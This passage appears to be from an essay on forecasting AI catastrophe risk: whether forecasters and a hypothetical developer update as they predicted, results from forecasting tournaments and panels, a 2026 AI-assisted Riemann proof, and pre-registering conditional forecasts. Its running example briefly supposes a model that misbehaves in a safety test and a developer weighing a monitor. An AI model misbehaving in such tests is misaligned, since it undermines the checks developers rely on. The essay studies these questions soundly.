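A developer's forecast of its own reaction can be right even if it later gives a different number. Suppose it forecasts 20% after a failure, but two-thirds of possible failures would be mild and lead it to say 12%, while one-third would be severe and lead it to say 36%. The average is 20%, so the forecast was right, although the developer will never say 20%. The forecast is wrong only if the developer's real reactions to many such results average something else.

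The 2023 adversarial collaboration provides slight evidence that people don't always change their minds as they said they would. Concerned participants mostly expected policy changes to matter little, and their median forecast was 21% whether or not the US required tests before deployment. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts at least partly because of the political and public reaction to AI that spring, one from 60% to 30%, another from 25% to 20%, and the third from 21% to 18%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this looks inconsistent. This may be partly because a broad shift in public attention can be more informative than any one rule. Still, one participant's forecast halved in two months, which suggests that at least that person had underestimated how much politics could change their mind.

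### How forecasters have done on AI

The sceptics in that project came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. If the more accurate forecasters had also agreed about the long-run risks, everyone else would have had a reason to move towards their view.

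People did not change their minds as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that accuracy barely correlated with views on long-run risk. However, the questions did not separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones very well. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, and individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that assumed nothing would change.

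The AI questions were more revealing. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

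If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models probably explains all four, so together they are closer to the evidence from a single question, which favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

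Forecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. The institute's monthly expert panel repeated one question from summer 2025 in April and May 2026, asking how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale of historical importance. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these averages for people who answered both times:

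| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between them. They had underestimated AI more, so this was the right direction. But individual forecasters disagreed a lot. Among experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Panellists gave a probability for every level, so the institute could apply Augenblick and Rabin's test, which also works for questions with many possible answers.

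This was a change in expected impact, and it doesn't show whether timelines changed. The panel also forecast when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, but there was no comparable forecast from 2025. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 and, if they did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

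Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

One of Todd's own forecasts was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% a year before that and 94% by September 2026. Todd had expected steady gains in percentage points, but progress was steadier on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as from 10% to 20%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so their errors were mainly about what AI could do. Todd chose which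 forecasts to revisit, so the tally is useful as a list of errors but is not a fair sample. It does agree with the tournament's results.

### A 2023 crux and the mathematics of 2026

One question from the adversarial collaboration has become relevant years early. The question was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. An AI system would count as "responsible" if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that people had identified the "key pieces of a solution" by prompting it.

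The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned participants did, with median estimates of 20% and 10%. AI researchers in general were more doubtful than either group. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027.

In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is on both the Millennium list and Hilbert's list of problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous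 problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and confirmed it the next day.

A strict panel could decide that Claude didn't supply the "key pieces" of the Riemann proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late on. But one solved problem is enough, and there is also the Navier–Stokes solution, so the answer is almost certainly "yes".

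Neither group expected this to matter much for the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% after a "yes" and 24% after a "no". The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%, respectively. The question scored 0.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and zero for the sceptics. If the participants react as they predicted, the mathematical proof should leave their forecasts of catastrophe almost unchanged. The project's forecasts date from 2023, so they can't show whether the participants did react that way.

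### Timing and catastrophe

The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timeline, as he described in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026). Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

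The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts the same month for a different reason. Its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

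These changes don't contradict the 2023 participants, who were forecasting something else. Both groups were already about 90% sure that AI would surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, and the danger from it doesn't depend on when it arrives, being certain that it was coming would raise the concerned group's forecast from 20% to only about 23%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.13%.

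An earlier date raises the risk more if rushing makes AI more dangerous. In this invented example, two people each raise their estimate of the chance that such AI arrives before 2035 from 30% to 80%.

| | Risk if AI arrives before 2035 | Risk otherwise | Risk before the news | Risk after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haste matters | 30% | 15% | 19.5% | 27% |
| Haste doesn't matter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

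Two people can shorten their AI timelines by the same amount while only one of them becomes more worried. Recording a shorter timeline as a rise in concern would misrepresent the person who didn't. Surveys need separate questions about timing and risk, followed by a question about how one affects the other.

A change in someone's timeline can change their decision even if their forecast of catastrophe stays the same. In the earlier choice between a quick monitor and a full theory of how models work, someone who shortened their timeline as Patel did might switch from the theory to the monitor.

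### What studies of persuasion have measured

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

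| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person who had heard nothing about the subject completes the 89.)

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The pattern by familiarity makes sense, because someone who already knows an argument has little to learn from hearing it again, but the expert row includes only two people. The study had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt they should sound more worried afterwards.

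Whether the audience changed its mind *rationally* is a separate matter. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. If they could have guessed beforehand that a talk by an advocate would make them more worried, they should already have been more worried. But the talk may have been better than they expected, and because they all heard the same one, their 35 changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to 35. Augenblick and Rabin's measure doesn't help much either, because from a starting point of exactly 50%, movement equals the uncertainty removed whatever the next forecast is. The organisers could have learned more by also asking people before the talk what they expected to answer afterwards.

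Kestin and Soares also found that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign of real updating. But a fluent speaker could equally have caused this, since hearing one side explained well can make people feel more confident without making them more accurate.

The evidence from scientists who have worked with their opponents is also weak. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed only 29 scholars, all from projects that had finished or nearly finished, and relied on self-reports. About a third said their beliefs had changed. None said the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own, while five complained that an opponent hadn't moved enough. The results were often mixed, and in those cases both sides could be right to think their view had survived. But it would be surprising if none of the scholars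 had been on the losing side, so some were probably protecting a theory.

### Why a predicted change might not happen

Suppose the carry-over study finds a failure and the developer says 8% instead of the 20% it promised. The developer may have reinterpreted the result. Perhaps the model misbehaved in only one strange scenario, which the developer now thinks no customer would ever create. That can be a good reason or an excuse, and it is hard to tell which once everyone knows the result.

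The wording of the mathematics question may explain why people's reactions differed from their predictions. It counted a theorem found by a specialised program and one found by a general-purpose model as the same event. A participant who in 2023 pictured a specialised program could reasonably react more strongly to Claude's part in the Riemann proof than they had predicted.

The developer may also have changed its mind before the final result. Suppose early results leak out and raise the chance of a failure from 20% to 90%. The developer's forecast of the risk should then rise to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2.5% = 18.25%, so a confirmed failure would add less than two points. Anyone who compared its forecasts from the day before and the day after the result would think it had hardly reacted, although it had moved exactly as promised. The mathematics question has the same problem, because AI had already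 solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026, and the Riemann proof surprised people less than it would have in 2023. The comparison should therefore start from the forecast made on the day of the promise.

Other events can cancel a predicted change of mind. The developer might install better monitoring while it waits, which would make a failure less dangerous. People also have a motive to find flaws in unwelcome results, such as bad news for a team that has promised its investors a release next month, or good news for a researcher publicly known for being worried.

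### Recording the prediction first

A written record can separate some of these explanations. One scholar in the survey advised collaborators to "be meticulous about notes, predictions, beliefs, conditional beliefs". Before the carry-over study, the developer could write:

- The risk is 6%, and the chance of a failure is 20%.
- After a success we would say 2.5% and release the model.
- After a failure in one kind of situation we would say 12%, and after failures in several kinds we would say 36%. In both cases we would hold the model back.
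- We will update the risk and the chance of a failure every week until the result arrives, and note any other news that changes either number.

The third line makes it harder for the developer to reinterpret a narrow failure afterward, because it has to decide how much one would matter before it knows the result. The weekly forecasts show whether the developer had already reacted, and the notes show what else changed its estimate. If the developer still says 8% after a narrow failure, it can't explain why it didn't update as planned by blaming the wording or saying it had already reacted.

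Recording the planned action matters as much as recording the forecast. The developer might say 12% after a narrow failure, as it predicted, but release the model despite planning not to. Its real threshold must then be above 12%, so the payoffs it used to rank the studies were wrong. A survey of beliefs alone would miss this error, which could affect every decision value on the list.

The developer should be free to depart from its prediction when it learns something it hadn't thought of, but a pattern of departures would count against it. If its reactions typically differ from its predictions by about ten percentage points in either direction, the average difference across 25 independent cases would still be uncertain by about two points. Nobody gets 25 such results before one release, so the developer would have to pool records across people and projects.

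The 2023 project looks like a good source of such records, with about 630 usable sets of answers from 22 people. But most of its questions come due in 2030, and each participant's forecast of catastrophe will then reflect all those answers at once. None of the participants predicted how they would react to the combination. To learn how people react to a single answer, researchers have to ask them again soon after it arrives. They can do that now with the mathematics question, before the other answers come in.

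The monthly expert panel could collect better evidence by asking for conditional forecasts on questions that will be answered within months. AI benchmark results change fast enough for this. In spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters expected the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach between three and four hours by the end of the year. Before the survey had closed, a new model reached three hours and six minutes. If panellists had also recorded how such a result would change their forecasts of risk, the institute could have used the next month's survey to check how well they predicted their own changes of mind, though not whether their forecasts of catastrophe were accurate.
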